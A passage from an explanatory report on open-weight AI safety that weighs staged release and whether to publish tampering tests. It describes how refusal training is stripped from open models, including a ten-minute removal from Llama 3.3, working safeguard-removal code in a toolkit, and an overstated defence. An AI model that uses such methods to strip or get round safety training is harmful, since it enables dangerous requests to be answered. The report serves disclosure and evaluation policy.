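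Casper and colleagues also note that there is no standard way to run tampering evaluations, and warn that this could reward superficial safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* goes further and describes release as left to the developer's judgement alone, without shared standards. Thinking Machines has proposed releasing models in stages, starting with monitored access and moving to hosted fine-tuning before open weights. A company that hosts fine-tuning can watch how people modify the model and withdraw access if a test missed something. That evidence would be especially valuable because the developer can still decide against releasing the weights.

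### Whether to publish the tests

Publishing a test lets other people find its mistakes. Qi and colleagues had the original code for TAR, so they could rerun it and show that TAR's resistance was much weaker than claimed. A shared suite also makes it harder for a developer to pick a weak attack and report that the model survived. Thinking Machines adds that only direct study of open weights let researchers understand how shallow refusal training is.

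The same code can save an attacker a lot of work. Akerman, a law firm, describes a Financial Times investigation in which a journalist used a free public tool to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than ten minutes and needed no specialist hardware, and the modified model answered dangerous requests that the original had refused. Automated search tools also do the tuning that might otherwise have stopped an unskilled attacker.

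How much harm publishing an attack adds depends on what is already available. Thousands of models with their refusal training removed are already public, so another suite of known attacks on ordinary refusal training probably adds little. A new attack that defeats an otherwise effective defence could add more. Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish, but an open-weight developer can fix only the next model, not the copies people already have. The best time to look for such an attack is therefore before release, when the developer can still act on it.

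These studies differ in how much they made public. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and kept the modified models private. They judged that the value of openness outweighed the small amount of help this gave attackers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* includes working code, with methods for removing safeguards, so that others can run and extend the tests. It also includes 1,111 questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but leaves out the answers because they could be dangerous.

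Withholding modified weights and hazardous answers seems right, since readers can judge a result without them. It is much harder to justify withholding scores, search budgets and risk thresholds, because they give an attacker little practical help and nobody can check a release claim without them. The settings of a successful new attack are a difficult case, because they help others confirm the result, but publishing them would make the attack available to everyone. A developer can instead share them privately with independent evaluators, who need enough time to check the result and the freedom to publish their conclusions.
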